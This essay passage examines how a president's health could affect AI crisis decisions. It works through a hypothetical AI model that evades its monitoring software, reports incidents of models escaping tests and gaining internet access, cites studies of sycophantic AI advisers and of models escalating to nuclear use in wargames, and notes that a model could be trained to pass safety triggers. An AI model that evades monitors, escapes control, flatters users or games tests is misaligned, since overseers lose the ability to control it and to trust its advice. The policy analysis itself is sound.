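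### A hypothetical 72 hours

In a hypothetical case, an American company tells the White House that its newest AI model, which banks and hospitals already use, has evaded the software that monitors it. Several large power companies will start using the model in 72 hours, and the president must decide by then whether to order a halt.

A two-week halt would cost the company's customers $3 billion. Serious harm from the model would cost $50 billion, and the halt would prevent it. On average, a halt is worth ordering when

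p × H > C,

where p is the chance of serious harm, H is the damage and C is the cost of the halt. The threshold here is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%.

| Hour | What is new | Sound decision | Rigid president | President behind a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company puts the chance of serious harm at 2% | Order tests, no halt yet | Announces that there will be no halt | Hears "2%" and orders no halt |
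| 24 | Government testers reproduce the evasion and raise the figure to 15% | Halt | Says the testers always wanted one | The chief of staff, worried about the stock market, keeps the report |
| 48 | The company can give the same protection by switching off one function, for $0.5 billion | Replace the halt with this restriction | Calls it a halt under another name | Never hears of it |
| 72 | The power companies are ready to start | Keep the restriction | Does nothing | Does nothing |

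Both presidents start with the right decision, which makes the later mistake harder to notice. The rigid president hears the new figure but refuses to use it, while the other president reasons correctly from an old figure. A healthy president with the same chief of staff would be more likely to ask what the testers had found. The third option requires so little that it would have been worth ordering at 2% if anyone had thought of it on the first day, but people with damaged executive function are especially bad at thinking of alternatives.

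The testers estimated that nothing serious would happen in 85 cases out of 100. In those cases, both presidents would appear to have stayed calm while the experts panicked. Real advisers would also disagree about every number in the calculation, and a president could always find an adviser who put the risk below 6%.

### Why mistakes would be hard to see

Wilson's biographers can compare his refusal to compromise with bargains he had struck a few months earlier in Paris. Leaders have no comparable record on AI. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI as an obstacle to innovation, but in 2026 his administration took more control over new models than Biden had sought, which the Center for American Progress calls a "stunning turn of events". A healthy president could have changed his mind because Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding ways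 to break into computers. Somebody looking for symptoms might still count the reversal as a sudden change of conduct.

The views of healthy colleagues helped in judging Eden, but they are less useful when few of those colleagues understand the subject. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen describes the most advanced models as probabilistic and increasingly autonomous, and says it is difficult even to define which ones the order covers. In June, officials saw a demonstration as grounds for withdrawing both models, while Anthropic saw nothing unusual in what it believes was the same demonstration. A cabinet secretary without technical training could not easily tell who was right, and would find it harder still to judge whether the president had weighed the matter properly.

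A rival's lead is also difficult to measure, because the strongest models may be secret. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump wanted the September summit because he feared that China was gaining the advantage. This explanation flatters China and may be wrong. If Trump or Xi acted on a mistaken belief about who was ahead, he would be making a mistake that many healthy people also make.

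### AI models as advisers

Leaders and their aides can also ask AI models what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the 21 games. Attacks with the largest weapons were rare. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when losing badly, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

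Those models played leaders in a game rather than advising them, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, a model that never proposes a concession would be a bad adviser in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which Kennedy settled partly through a secret concession. This flaw would most harm a leader who could no longer think of such an option without help.

A more ordinary danger is that AI models tend to agree with the people who use them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested the effects in two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a personal conflict and saw a reply that either endorsed what they had done or was closer to what most people would say. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. People who received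 the sycophantic replies became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers with a chatbot's help. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" will never discover that it is "numbers going up" if every example the chatbot offers fits the first guess. An unmodified chatbot hindered people and raised their confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often.

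*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The model in this experiment was measurably sycophantic, yet on average its advice brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. It also made people more confident. When the researchers made the model more flattering, choices converged less. The researchers do not rule out harm in other settings, such as politics and conflict between groups.

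The results are compatible if a model helps people who lack information and misleads those who mainly want support for a guess. A head of state may be in either position. None of the experiments tested people with cognitive impairment, so the effect on an ailing leader can only be inferred. Someone with anosognosia (unawareness of one's own impairment) would probably be worse than most people at noticing that a model was only agreeing with them.

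An AI adviser could also help. Aides could instruct a model to argue against the leader's first choice every time, as Louis Howe did for Franklin Roosevelt, and unlike an aide, the model would have no job to lose. But the leader could stop using it, and whoever set it up would decide what information it had, so it could not replace an aide who had independent access to the facts.

### How much depends on the leader

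AI companies make many of the most important decisions about AI without involving a president. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

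Officials also act without the president's daily attention. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Such a deadline applies whether or not the president is well.

Even in good health, few presidents could follow a technical argument about whether a model had evaded its monitor, and most would depend on their advisers. But a healthy president can ask those advisers to explain, notice when two of them disagree, and remember days later what they said. Vascular disease and Alzheimer's disease impair these abilities.

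For most AI decisions, including routine releases and company pauses, the quality of the agencies and of the advice the president receives probably matters more than his health. His health could matter a great deal in the few cases where the government has to deal with a foreign state, because no company can negotiate with Xi, decide how to respond to a theft by a foreign intelligence service or change the rules for nuclear weapons.

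### Second signatures, delays and decisions in advance

Nick Wilson proposes requiring several people to authorise a nuclear launch. The same rule could apply to any plan to give AI a role in nuclear command. No government needs to make that change in a hurry, so the delay from requiring a second signature would do almost no harm.

If an emergency shutdown of an AI model requires a second official's signature, much depends on who that official is. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shutdown bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security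 order a company to shut down a model after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, all of whom the president can dismiss. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* makes a similar objection, that the Trump administration itself would decide when to use the power.

Requiring a signature from someone outside the executive branch would be a better check but harder to arrange. The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override such orders. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

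Requiring a second signature also protects only against harmful orders. In the hypothetical, both presidents fail by doing nothing, so there is no order for a second official to refuse to sign.

Waiting periods have the same limitation, and they do more harm when speed matters. Suppose the harm in the hypothetical, if it comes, is equally likely to come on any of the next 30 days. At a 15% probability of harm, the expected damage is $7.5 billion, so a compulsory three-day wait before a halt would let through about a tenth of it, or $750 million. A wait makes more sense before retaliation against a foreign state, because the evidence usually improves with time and the act is hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a short delay is justified there too.

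A halt is easier to reverse, so it can take effect before it is reviewed. The AI Kill Switch Act does roughly this. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the bill sets no expiry date for a halt, so if the secretary or president had stopped attending to such matters, a mistaken halt might continue until a court ended it. Making a halt lapse after two weeks unless the secretary renewed it with written reasons would prevent this without delaying urgent halts.

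The bill also might not cover a company that ran a dangerous model only for its own research, because it applies to companies that offer a model to others.

Preparing decisions in advance is the only one of these remedies that deals with drift. A president could sign a rule while well stating, for example, that if two independent teams confirm that a model has evaded its monitoring, the Commerce Department will halt it unless the president objects in writing within 24 hours. Inaction would then lead to a halt. In the hypothetical, this rule would have prevented the gatekeeper from stopping the halt by withholding a report, but the rigid president could still have stopped it by objecting, and would have done so.

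Such rules can quickly become outdated because AI changes faster than governments revise their plans. A trigger that made sense for one year's models may miss the next year's, or go off constantly. A company that knew the exact trigger could also train its model to pass the test without making it safer. The president would therefore have to review the rules every few months. Staff should record what the president asked at each review and the reasons for any changes. If that president's judgment, or a later president's, came into doubt, colleagues and doctors would at last have earlier conduct on AI to compare it with.
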